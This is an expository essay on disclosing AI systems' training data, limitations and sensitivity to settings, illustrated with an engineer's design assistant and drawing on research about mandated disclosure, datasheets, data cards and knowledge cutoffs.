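# Responsible AI by design: disclosing training data, limitations and sensitivity to settings

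## What responsible design asks of an AI system that works with people

An AI system that works with people is responsible by design when its makers build it so that those people can learn what data went into it, where it fails, and how much its results depend on how it is set up. They learn this through disclosure, which is information about the system that its developer or deployer gives to people outside the team that built it. The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The deployer, often a different company, puts the model into a product or a workplace.

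### Shared work and delegated work

A collaborating system produces output that a person uses, edits or overrules in shared work, such as a machine translation that a translator corrects. A spam filter is different because it bins a message before anyone sees it. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) base the distinction on who makes the decision. Viewers can send corrections to a video recommender, but the software still picks the next video. In their other example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a painful knee, the software flags the patient's diabetes, and the physician then weighs the pain against the risk.

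A single profession can include both work to automate and work for people and AI to share. In finance, for example, Natarajan and colleagues put fraud detection in the first group and investment advice in the second. They also note that the main concern depends on who decides. If the software decides and people only correct it, designers have to ask whether those people are credible, whereas if a person decides, the pressing question is how much of the system that person can see.

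Products vary in how much control they give the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator can rewrite the software's plan and take over at any moment. A consultant can send comments but may have no way to take control, and an observer can only watch. By the definition above, the system collaborates with the user in every role except observer, though only barely with an approver. Disclosure matters here because, as Feng and colleagues note, a user who knows an agent's strengths and weaknesses can decide which tasks to hand over and which to keep.

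Their main claim is that developers choose the level of autonomy, and that a capable model does not force a high one. Usage figures fit this. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, compared its chat products with Claude Code, an agent built for long tasks. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Part of the gap remained when both products ran the same model. So "collaborating" describes an arrangement between a person and a product, and the same model can serve in several. (A single prompt does not rule out review, either. The person may still edit the finished post, but has had fewer chances to catch a mistake along the way.)

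The word "collaboration" needs some care because, as *Humanwashing* (2026) warns, it can make software sound like a colleague. The definition requires only a person with the power to change the result. A person and an AI system working together also do not always outperform the better of the two working alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating review of experiments, found that AI help improved human performance but did not produce this kind of synergy.

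### What training fixes and what stays adjustable

A conventional program contains rules that a programmer wrote. In an essay in Google PAIR's *People + AI Research 2019 Symposium Reader* (2019), David Weinberger uses weather forecasting to contrast this kind of program with machine learning. A conventional forecasting program starts from what meteorologists know about moist air and cold air, he writes, whereas machine learning starts from data, with almost no prior model, and finds the correlations statistically.

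In rough outline, training software feeds a language model a stretch of text, measures how badly it predicted the next fragment, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the prediction slightly. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then refine the model for particular kinds of work, a stage called post-training. Heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* relays an international panel of scientists' finding that recent gains come increasingly from this stage. All the material used in either stage is training data, including web text, licensed books, users' conversations, answers written by hired experts and text generated by another model. The weights stop changing when training ends.

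When the model runs, it takes the user's text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Weinberger gives a simpler example: software that reads a handwritten digit computes ten probabilities, one for each digit, even if the user sees only "5". Because these outputs are chosen from probabilities, even a very good system should be expected to make some errors.

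A setting is anything that someone can change without retraining the model. Settings include the wording of the prompt, with any hidden instructions the deployer adds, and temperature, a number that governs how often the model picks a less likely fragment of text. They also include numerical precision, how much the model reasons before it answers, and the databases and tools connected to it. The model version is effectively a setting for deployers too, since they can switch versions without doing any training themselves. Users may notice only the effect of a change. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) mentions autocomplete systems that suggest different words for the same text after an update.

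The developer, the deployer and the user of an AI system each know different things. The developer knows what went into training and which tests it ran. The deployer knows the hidden instructions and the temperature setting, but usually knows only what the developer chose to share about the training data. The user knows the job (the patient, the client, the building site) and sees the system's answer.

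### An engineer and her assistant

Suppose a company sells an assistant that helps structural engineers choose parts. The developer trained the underlying model mostly on documents about steel buildings, and nobody has tested it on earthquake loads. It also recommends a different part for the same job when the temperature setting changes. An engineer is using it to pick brackets for a timber-framed school in a town that gets regular tremors.

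The system's recommendation for timber reads as fluently as one for steel would, so the text gives the engineer no reason to doubt it. She has a reason if she knows that the training data was mostly about steel. Steel usually bends a good deal before it breaks, while timber can split suddenly, so patterns learned from steel could mislead her where a bracket meets a beam. She checks those joints against the timber code first.

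She could not have worked out the gap in testing from the training data. Steel buildings stand in earthquake zones too, so she couldn't tell from "mostly steel" whether anyone had tested the assistant on earthquake loads. Its earthquake advice may be sound, but no one has evidence either way, so she does that calculation without the assistant.

The answer also depends on the temperature, which the deployer sets. She asks once and gets one bracket, but at another temperature she would have got a different one. If both brackets would hold, they differ only in cost. If only one would, a setting she has never seen affected whether her first answer was safe. Once she knows the temperature, she can ask several times and work out the choice by hand if the answers disagree. She can also record it so that a colleague who repeats the query next month can use the same setting. Fixing the temperature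 at a low value would make the answers steadier, but not necessarily correct.

A competent engineer should check every part, whatever has been disclosed. But checking takes time, and disclosure can help her decide where to look hardest.

People in comparable jobs do ask for this kind of disclosure. *Transparency and Accountability*, a textbook chapter on responsible AI engineering, reports a study of what radiologists wanted to know before trusting a system for cancer prognosis. They asked what data it had learned from, how varied that data was, and what the system had difficulty with. None of the questions the chapter lists concerns versions or settings. These may not matter much in radiology, but it seems more likely that people don't ask about settings they have never heard of. If so, the information has to be disclosed without anyone asking for it.

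### Where "by design" comes from

The phrase "by design" comes from privacy. According to Fordham University's *Privacy by Design*, Ann Cavoukian, then Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, set out the idea in the mid-1990s, with seven principles. In her own *Privacy by Design*, Cavoukian wants protection built into a system's architecture before problems arise, not "bolted on" later. She also wants it to be the default, so that a person who does nothing is still protected, and she wants outsiders to be able to verify that the system operates as promised.

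These also apply to disclosure. The engineer should not have to write to the company to learn about the earthquake tests. There is also a more practical reason to start early. A developer that adopts a transparency policy only the week before release may be unable to reconstruct a list of sources it didn't record while collecting them, and it can't report the results of tests that nobody ran.

Value-sensitive design is the other, broader ancestor. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines it as an approach that accounts for human values throughout the design process. One of the paper's examples is cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. Browsers of the late 1990s told users something about cookies, but not what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring, and they accepted all cookies by default. Friedman and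 colleagues therefore distinguish disclosure, giving people accurate information about likely benefits and harms, from comprehension, people interpreting that information correctly. They also found that when a browser interrupts too often, people learn to click through without reading.

Another of their cases, UrbanSim, is close to what the engineer needs. It simulates land use and transport for towns whose residents disagree about roads and housing. The team published the source code and ran sensitivity analyses. They also tested the model by starting it with 1980 data from Eugene and Springfield, simulating forward to 1994, and comparing the output with what had happened. They considered indirect stakeholders too, meaning people who never use the software but are affected by its results. In the invented example, these are the pupils.

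Weinberger's 2019 essay "Responsible by Design" brought the phrase to machine learning. Weinberger wants more than disclosure: the people a system affects should take part in designing it, and its makers should consider redress for those it fails. Disclosure alone is a narrow standard, because a company could publish every relevant fact about a product it should never have built. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, complain of a gap between high-level goals and actual practice. Disclosure is at least concrete enough to check, for example by finding out whether the engineer received the test results.

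Amershi and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, made the best-known attempt to turn such aims into instructions for designers. They condensed more than 150 recommendations into 18 guidelines. The first is "Make clear what the system can do." The second is "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do", which they explain as helping users understand how often it may make mistakes. They then had 49 design practitioners look for examples of the guidelines in 20 popular products. The practitioners found that the products mostly followed the first guideline but often violated the second, even though it was relevant to them.

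A product could be credited with following a guideline even when it told users little. One participant said a music service followed the second guideline because it introduced songs with "we think you'll like". That wording is enough for a song, but an engineer who reads "we think this bracket will fit" doesn't learn how often such predictions are wrong. None of the 18 guidelines deals with training data, perhaps because the products were things like route planners and step counters from before chat assistants arrived. Datasheets, which describe a dataset, and model cards, which describe a model, provide some of this missing information.

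### What disclosure is not

It is easy to mistake an explanation of one output for a disclosure about the system. In the study by Amershi and colleagues, eight answers from design professionals confused the guideline on what a system can do with the one on why it did something, and the team reworded both. A navigation app in the study labelled its suggestion as the fastest route. This label explains the suggestion, but it does not tell the driver how often the app is wrong, provide access to the model, or make anyone accountable if the driver misses a train. The engineer's assistant could likewise explain truthfully that it chose a bracket for its load rating without ever mentioning earthquakes.

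Conversely, a system can disclose information without explaining its results. An activity tracker in the same study listed everything it measured and how. The list is a modest form of disclosure, but it does not explain an odd step count on a given day, provide a copy of the model or commit anyone to correcting errors.

Open release means publishing the weights so that anyone can download and run the model. A developer can do this without publishing anything about the training data, and no reader can recover a list of sources from the weights. The engineer could then run the model at every temperature and still not know about the steel. In practice, openness and disclosure do tend to go together. Developers of open models scored above average in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025), which scores developers on what they make public, though training data was among the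 subjects on which companies were most opaque.

Accountability concerns who must answer when something goes wrong, and it can exist without disclosure. *Transparency and Accountability* compares a company that builds on someone else's model to a carmaker, which is liable for a car with defective tyres even though another firm made them. The company that sells the engineer's assistant could likewise be liable without knowing what the model was trained on. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) instead holds users responsible for outcomes, even while the automation is in control, and concludes that they must be able to take over completely. These positions are compatible, since the law can hold a seller liable for a faulty tool and an engineer liable for the drawings she signs. But being able to take over is of limited use to someone who doesn't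 know when to do it, and the engineer has no reason to reject a plausible bracket if nobody has told her about the missing earthquake tests.

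## The argument that disclosure makes a system more responsible

If someone tells the engineer that nobody has tested her assistant on earthquake loads, she can do that calculation herself, and the school is probably safer for it. This is the case for disclosure in miniature. It sounds too obvious to need defending, but people have made the same case for loan terms, contract small print and hospital scorecards, often with disappointing results. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

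1. The developer knows the relevant facts about the system.
2. The developer states those facts truthfully and specifically.
3. The statement reaches someone who can act on it.
4. That person acts on it, or the developer improves the system because it expects people to read the statement.
5. Outcomes improve when people or developers respond in this way.

The argument fails if any of these five premises is false. If each held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about one case in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

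In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue that disclosure works only if lawmakers, the companies disclosing and the people reading all do a difficult job well, which rarely happens. They criticise laws that require a standard disclosure, but accept that information can help people decide. Many of the difficulties they describe would also affect voluntary model cards.

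### What the developer knows

The developer of the engineer's assistant knows which tests it skipped, but it may know less about why its training data looks the way it does. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) describes how people improvise when they build datasets, making decisions that affect everything downstream. Afterwards, someone writes up the process as a tidy sequence of steps. The write-up can correctly list everything in the dataset without explaining why any of it is there. Orr worries that outsiders can't contest a choice if they don't know anyone made one.

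One of Orr's examples is web crawlers, the programs that find and download pages. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own, and outsiders don't know how these crawlers discover new pages or which pages they collect first. Research that Orr cites suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked pages in English from established institutions. The training data for an assistant built on pages like these might include little of what Japanese engineers have written about timber houses and earthquakes. The developer could truthfully disclose that it used "public web pages" without revealing this gap, and might not even know about it.

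In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency as an ideal. One is that people can see everything inside a system without understanding how it behaves. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers had full access to the design but still couldn't say exactly where the fault lay. What people see also goes out of date, because the software and its surroundings keep changing. Ananny and Crawford would therefore rather examine how people, software and institutions work together than look only at the code.

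Defenders of disclosure can reply that the engineer doesn't need to know how the weights work. A developer can know that a system hasn't been tested on earthquake loads without understanding its weights. Orr's complaint also seems to be an argument for writing more down, and earlier, since Orr finds the process and the reasons missing from current disclosures.

Disclosure requirements can also lead organizations to learn things they didn't know about their own work. Some American states require vocational schools to publish graduation rates, exam results and graduates' job prospects. Ben-Shahar and Schneider count the necessary record-keeping as a burden, and it does fall hardest on small schools. But a school has to work out its graduation rate before it can publish it. Similarly, a team that has to fill in a datasheet may notice that nearly all its sources concern steel while there is still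 time to correct this.

### Whether the statement is true and specific

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, identify three gaps in current transparency rules for training data. The specification gap is between what a rule is meant to achieve and the information it requires. The enforcement gap is between having a rule and making sure that companies comply with it. The impact gap is between publishing information and changing what developers do or what the public understands.

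Suppose a woman wants to know whether a model learned from her posts about an illness. A law may require the developer to state whether its data includes personal information, but a "yes" doesn't answer her question. She would need a way to ask whether a given document was in the training set, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires this. An auditor who wants to know whether the data represents a population would need all of it or a large random sample. Even that wouldn't show whether the model is fair, because a balanced dataset can produce an unfair model, and a developer can compensate for a lopsided one by giving extra weight to examples from under-represented groups during training.

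Shen and colleagues examine the enforcement of nutrition labels, which advocates of AI disclosure often hold up as a model. Enforcement in the United States has been poor. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) randomly sampled products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for regulating food labels, both later stopped random sampling. From 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained two court injunctions for misleading labels. Consumers can't sue under federal law, but competitors can. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over its claims about pomegranate juice while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating POM's own health claims.

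An inspector who has only the finished model can't check most statements about its training data the way a chemist can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice. Developers also have a reason to be vague, because naming the copyrighted books they used gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. Shen and colleagues point out that the penalty for saying too little may cost less than such a lawsuit.

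The best reply is that a specific statement gives people something to check. POM could sue Coca-Cola because Coca-Cola had made a claim about its juice. If a developer writes that it tested its assistant on 400 timber joints under earthquake loads, a former employee can contradict it, or an outside laboratory can repeat the tests. A statement like "we take safety seriously" gives them little to check. Statements about performance are also easier to check than statements about data, since outsiders can run their own tests on the product. The evidence from Shen and colleagues counts heavily against disclosure that nobody checks, but they themselves want to repair disclosure rather than give it up. They recommend clear goals, a standard format, and an agency with enough money and authority to enforce the rules.

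### Who reads it

Ben-Shahar and Schneider are most persuasive when they show how rarely people read what is disclosed to them. A website called PC Pitstop put a clause in a software licence promising $1,000 to a user who responded, and nobody did until four months and 3,000 downloads later. Another study they cite found that about one person in a thousand scrolled through the standard terms of an online contract, and that those who did spent a median of 29 seconds on the page.

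Putting more effort into explaining a disclosure helps less than one might hope. Researchers tried to teach patients how health insurers' payments to doctors could create conflicts of interest. They posted the information, followed up by phone, and used repetition and simple quiz questions to reinforce it. Patients learned a good deal, but most still couldn't answer more than half of the questions correctly. The later book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) concludes more generally that "if disclosure could work, it would be working now."

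A company can make important information harder to find by publishing too much. Ananny and Crawford describe an organisation that answers a request for its records by printing all of them, hundreds of reams, so that someone has to search by hand for anything incriminating. A developer could do something similar by listing thousands of data sources in no particular order.

But most of these readers are novices facing a decision they seldom make. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that people who make a decision regularly become expert at it, and the engineer chooses structural parts for a living. A line about earthquake loads concerns a calculation she already knows how to do. This is probably the main reason to expect disclosure to work better for professionals using AI at work than for people clicking through a licence. It applies much less to a general chat assistant, whose users include almost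 everyone.

Disclosure can work without every user reading the document. Shen and colleagues want rules that help journalists, academics and non-profit groups explain disclosures to everyone else. If each of 200 readers independently has a 2% chance of spotting a serious omission, the chance that at least one of them spots it is about 98%. This figure is probably too high, since readers with similar training tend to miss the same things. It also applies only to problems that one person can find for everyone, such as a missing earthquake test, and not to a detail that matters for a single school.

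Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that expert readers protect people who don't read disclosures. The cable company Comcast let customers opt out of compulsory arbitration if they wrote in within 30 days, which helped only those who had read the small print. They add that consumer watchdogs often rely on their own trials rather than on companies' disclosures. *Transparent to whom*, a paper on accountability for algorithms, concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. A new AI product in a small trade may not have such an audience.

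### Coin jars and conflicts of interest

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the most troubling experiment on what happens when the right person does read a disclosure. The advisers in the experiment gain if their client gets the answer wrong, and they disclose this conflict of interest. Cain's doctoral thesis, which has the same title, gives the full design.

The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were estimators, who guessed the value of six jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from roughly three feet away. The others were advisers, who examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.

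In one group, advisers as well as estimators earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators in one of these two groups were not told this. In the other, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser earned money. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
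|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers who knew that the estimator had read the warning raised their suggestions by another $4. Estimators moved about $2.50 further from the advice than they did without the warning, but this difference was not statistically significant and was too small to cancel the increase. High and low guesses cancelled out, leaving the estimators' average guess of $18.14 almost exactly right, but individual errors grew by a statistically significant amount. Estimators also earned less, though this difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052).

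Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers might behave like this. The strategic reason is that an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice inflates it to compensate. The moral reason is that an adviser who would normally feel guilty about misleading someone feels freer to do it once "the audience has been warned". Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) studied both mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

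Cain acknowledges a flaw in the coin-jar experiment. People tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. A second experiment, with 261 participants, used four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each adviser stayed with the same estimator for four rounds, and advisers had to write the disclosure by hand. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 without disclosing it and $255,394 when they disclosed it. Estimators discounted the advice, but again not by enough.

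Later work qualifies these findings without overturning them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that laboratory results disagree, and that feedback, penalties and professional norms may reduce the harm. They also argue that the experiments with more encouraging results often made the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

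How much of this applies to AI is uncertain. Moral licence would have to affect the people who build and sell a language model, since the model itself doesn't feel guilt. For example, a sales team that has put "not tested on earthquake loads" in the documentation may feel freer to sell the assistant to firms in earthquake zones.

The two kinds of disclosure also differ in how readers can use them. An estimator who learns that her adviser wants a high guess still has to work out how much to subtract, whereas the engineer learns which calculation to redo. The experiment is therefore better evidence about disclosing a company's motives than a product's limits, though it shows that a true, prominent and well-understood warning can leave people worse off.

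### Restaurant grades and what developers do

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, argue that disclosure can work if governments design it well. They studied 18 policies in the United States and elsewhere and found that such policies are often ineffective or counterproductive because the information is incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people who receive it. They say successful policies provide accurate information, keep ahead of companies looking for loopholes, and start from what ordinary people need. The American Prospect's *Sunlight Solution*, a review of the book, lists further conditions, including performance measures that people can generally agree on and users who are willing and able to make better choices.

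Restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles County is the standard success story, and it opens the book's chapter "What Makes Transparency Work?" The county puts a letter grade in each restaurant's window. Diners see it when they are choosing where to eat, understand it without training, and can easily go elsewhere if the grade is poor. The risk of losing customers gives the restaurant a reason to clean its kitchen. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that the grades seem to have influenced diners and improved hygiene, citing a 2003 study by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie.

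That study also reported fewer hospital admissions for food poisoning, but Daniel Ho and two co-authors re-analysed the evidence in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness. A salmonella outbreak had raised cases in southern California before grading began, so the later fall looked like a benefit of the grades. Shen and colleagues, including Ho, cite his 2012 work on restaurant grading for the point that policing disclosures can draw inspectors away from worse offences.

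So customers and restaurants can both respond to a disclosure without producing the health benefit that justified it. Other cases are less ambiguous. One study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe found that after hospitals began publishing report cards, doctors and hospitals became reluctant to treat severely ill patients, who could worsen their results. Another found that nursing homes shifted effort to what was scored, with no sign of better care overall. After American law made sesame a declared allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient. Shen and colleagues explain that companies were less likely to face a penalty for over-reporting. An AI developer could similarly improve its scores on the published tests and neglect everything else, or attach every conceivable warning to every product.

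Shen and colleagues add that most developers train on as much of the internet as they can get, so a customer who dislikes the practice might find no capable model built without it. This is a serious objection if disclosure is supposed to work through the market, but it matters less for the engineer. A diner who sees a bad grade can only eat there or leave. The engineer shares the work with the assistant, so she can act on the information without changing supplier, by keeping the assistant for choosing steel parts and doing the earthquake calculations without it.

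Disclosure might also improve a system before anyone reads it. When a team has to write "not tested on earthquake loads" in a list of limitations, someone may well ask how long the tests would take. If the team then runs them, the assistant improves even if no customer opens the document. This is the most attractive reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's points about readers, because it doesn't depend on anyone reading the disclosure. But the evidence is thin. The closest parallel in their survey is a set of studies that found significant improvements in care after hospitals began publishing results, and critics object that hospitals may have been choosing easier patients.

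### What evidence would settle the argument

All five premises are largely empirical, though two of them also require a value judgment about which facts are relevant or which outcomes count as better. Another defence of disclosure, which doesn't depend on evidence, is that a person may be owed the facts about a tool she relies on, whether or not they change what she does. That would make disclosure a duty, but it wouldn't show that disclosure makes anyone safer.

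Researchers could test what developers know by comparing finished documentation with notes and emails from the time. This would also show how much tidying there is for Orr's critique to explain. To test truthfulness, an inspector could check a random sample of statements against the underlying records, as the FDA did in 1994. Testing whether disclosures reach people would be even easier. Researchers could ask working engineers, a week after they start using an assistant, what it has not been tested on.

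Finding out what people do with the information requires an experiment in which some engineers, chosen at random, receive the disclosure and the rest don't. Experiments of this kind with AI users do exist. The useful measure is whether the engineers redo the right calculations, since a rise in trust or satisfaction would be hard to interpret. For developers, the useful evidence would be the dates in their own records. If teams regularly ran a new test after someone had drafted the sentence admitting that it was missing, that would indicate that documentation changes how they build.

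Outcomes are the hardest to measure. The coin-jar experiment could measure them because the researchers knew what was in each jar. In the engineer's case, independent reviewers would have to check finished designs for errors, across enough projects to detect rare failures. They would also have to check for errors unrelated to the disclosed risks, since an engineer who spends an extra hour on earthquake loads may spend an hour less on fire safety.

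## What can be disclosed about training data

The engineer benefits from knowing that the assistant learned mostly from documents about steel. Its developer could tell her much more, and the information available depends partly on where the data came from.

### Where the data comes from

Nearly all developers start with public text, which they crawl themselves or download as ready-made datasets. That supply is close to running out, as Wan notes, so they have also turned to licensed archives, users' conversations, human-written examples and synthetic text.

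Each kind of training data needs its own description because different people have a stake in it. Website owners want to know the crawler's name and how to keep it out. People who chat with an assistant want to know whether the company trains on their conversations and how it tells users. For licensed work, it matters who was paid, because a publisher can sign a contract without passing any of the money on to its writers. For human-written examples, the instructions matter as well as the wages, because people told to write short answers will teach the model to give short answers. Readers also need to know which model produced any synthetic text, because a new model can pick up that model's mistakes.

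Wan's index scores developers on these points separately, but for most kinds of data it covers only the five largest sources, so a manual on timber joints could easily be left out.

### From a description to the data itself

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures by how much access outsiders get to the data. At the lowest level, the developer only describes the data: its size, its sources, whether it includes personal, copyrighted or synthetic material, and how the team cleaned it. From this description, the engineer can learn what sort of documents her assistant was trained on, but not whether they include a particular document, such as the current timber code.

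The developer can also describe the supply chain, meaning who collected the data, when, from whom, under what licence, and how much the people who labelled it were paid. This can help a buyer judge whether the developer obtained its data fairly, though it may reveal little about the content. Such disclosures are very hard to check, because questioning the model can't establish what a worker earned. Shen and colleagues expect regulators to depend on complaints from workers and vendors. They cite investigative reporting, not a company disclosure, for the finding that Kenyan annotators did traumatic work without job security.

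A membership query goes further by letting an outsider submit a document and learn whether it is in the training data. Someone who wrote a handbook on timber joints could find out whether the developer used it, but would learn nothing about documents she didn't think to submit. The answer also depends on what counts as a match, since a simple text search can miss a paraphrase, a translation or a copy with a typo. Shen and colleagues describe research in which language models reproduced passages although the training data contained none of their original word sequences, so a truthful "no" doesn't show that a model can't reproduce the text.

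With subset access, outsiders see part of the data. If the developer draws 1,000 documents at random and 30 concern timber, timber makes up about 3% of all the documents, give or take one percentage point. If the developer picks the documents itself, the subset only illustrates what the data looks like. Even a random sample will usually miss rare items, since a document that appears once among 100 million has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being in a sample of 1,000.

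Someone with full access to the training data, and the equipment to search that much text, can answer nearly any question about its content. But the text doesn't record whether people agreed to the use of their words or what the annotators earned.

More access to training data isn't always more useful. According to Shen and colleagues, a customer who wants to avoid products trained on personal data needs only a description of the content. A description is also enough for an engineer if it mentions materials.

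### Datasheets

The best-known format for such descriptions comes from electronics, where a capacitor's manufacturer publishes a datasheet with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that every dataset should have one too. Their questions fall into seven groups:

- **Motivation:** why the team created the dataset, for whom, and with whose money.
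- **Composition:** what each item represents, how many there are, whether they are a sample of something larger, what is missing or wrong, and whether the data identifies people or contains confidential, offensive or sensitive material.
- **Collection:** how and when the team obtained the data, who did the work and for what pay, whether an ethics board reviewed it, and whether the people described knew, agreed and could change their minds.
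- **Preprocessing:** what the team removed, altered or labelled, and whether it kept the raw data.
- **Uses:** what people have done with the dataset, what else they could do, and what they should not do.
- **Distribution:** who can get it, when, and under what licence or export rules.
- **Maintenance:** who looks after it, where to find a list of errors, and what happens to old versions.

Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They want people to write the answers without automation, partly to make a team think before it collects any data. An early version put the legal and ethical questions in their own section, but product teams tended to avoid answering them, so the later version spreads them across the other sections.

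For the engineer's assistant, five of the answers might look like this (the questions are paraphrased and the details invented):

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the team create the dataset? | To train an assistant that recommends structural parts. The first customers built steel-framed warehouses. |
| Is it a representative sample? | No. Of 1 million documents, 88% concern steel, 9% concrete and 3% timber. Steel manufacturers put more of their catalogues online. |
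| When did the team collect the documents, and how old are they? | The team collected them from January to March 2026. Half date from before 2012. |
| What did the team remove? | Duplicates, unreadable scans, and everything not in English. |
| What should nobody use it for? | Choosing timber connections without an independent check. |

The answer about removals may be the most useful because it is the hardest to guess. The team dropped everything not in English, including whatever it had collected from Japan on timber houses and earthquakes. The table doesn't mention the missing earthquake tests, which belong in a model card because they concern the model.

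*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that the sections on uses and motivation were the most complete, while those on collection and processing were the least. Even a completed datasheet doesn't establish what a dataset contains, and Gebru and colleagues say explicitly that they don't intend it as proof.

### Data statements and data cards

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) describes a document designed specifically for language data. The document focuses on the speakers and annotators, recording their age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class. It also covers why the curators chose the texts, the setting in which people spoke or wrote, the genre, and the exact variety of the language, such as "English as spoken in Palo Alto, California" rather than just "English". Bender and Friedman cite surveys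 of two conferences in which between 33% and 81% of papers did not even name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English.

A data statement is meant to have a long version for the dataset's own documentation and a summary of 60 to 100 words for every later paper that uses the dataset. *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024) sets out the current template, which has grown to 17 elements, including limitations and maintenance.

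Google researchers Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) introduced data cards in *Data Cards*, and worked with 12 company teams on 22 of them. A card covers up to 31 themes, with questions at three depths. For sensitive personal attributes, for example, a team states whether the dataset contains any, then whether it collected them on purpose, and finally why, and how this might affect use. Teams found questions at the third depth hardest because they had to put into words things they knew but had never written down. The answers helped both readers and teams judge risks. Some teams copied the finished card of a similar dataset, including its errors, or wrote "N/A" when they weren't sure.

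Pushkarna and colleagues intend data cards only for readers with access to technical expertise. They say that people who use a finished product need different explanations, within the product. The engineer is one of these people, so a data card would go to the company that sells her the assistant. That company would have to turn "3% timber" into a warning that she sees when she asks about timber.

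### What a knowledge cutoff tells her

Many developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training data ends. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed in *Dated Data* that this date can be misleading. They distinguish the reported cutoff from the effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a source that best matches the model's knowledge. In their example, someone takes tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, unaware that the model's knowledge of the tax code dates from 2022.

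To measure effective cutoffs, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and calculated several models' perplexity on each version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N fragments it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. If the model gave every correct fragment a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. Lower values mean that the text is more familiar, so the month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff.

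Three of the models had trained only on the Pile, a public dataset with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, and their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia text from that date. RedPajama's data included a copy from March 2023, yet the model trained on it best matched Wikipedia from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in that data were versions from before 2023. New web crawls pick up many old pages, and the software that removes duplicates had missed copies with small differences. Building codes could well have the same problem, since people keep quoting an old edition long after a new one appears.

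A model can also have learned about a change and still answer as if it hadn't happened. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. When the prompt gave no date, 12 of 16 models answered only from the old map in at least 89% of cases involving one group of absorbed units. Asking about the reform by name drew out information that a plain question didn't. Models may answer from the old map because so much older text describes it, though the paper doesn't measure training data.

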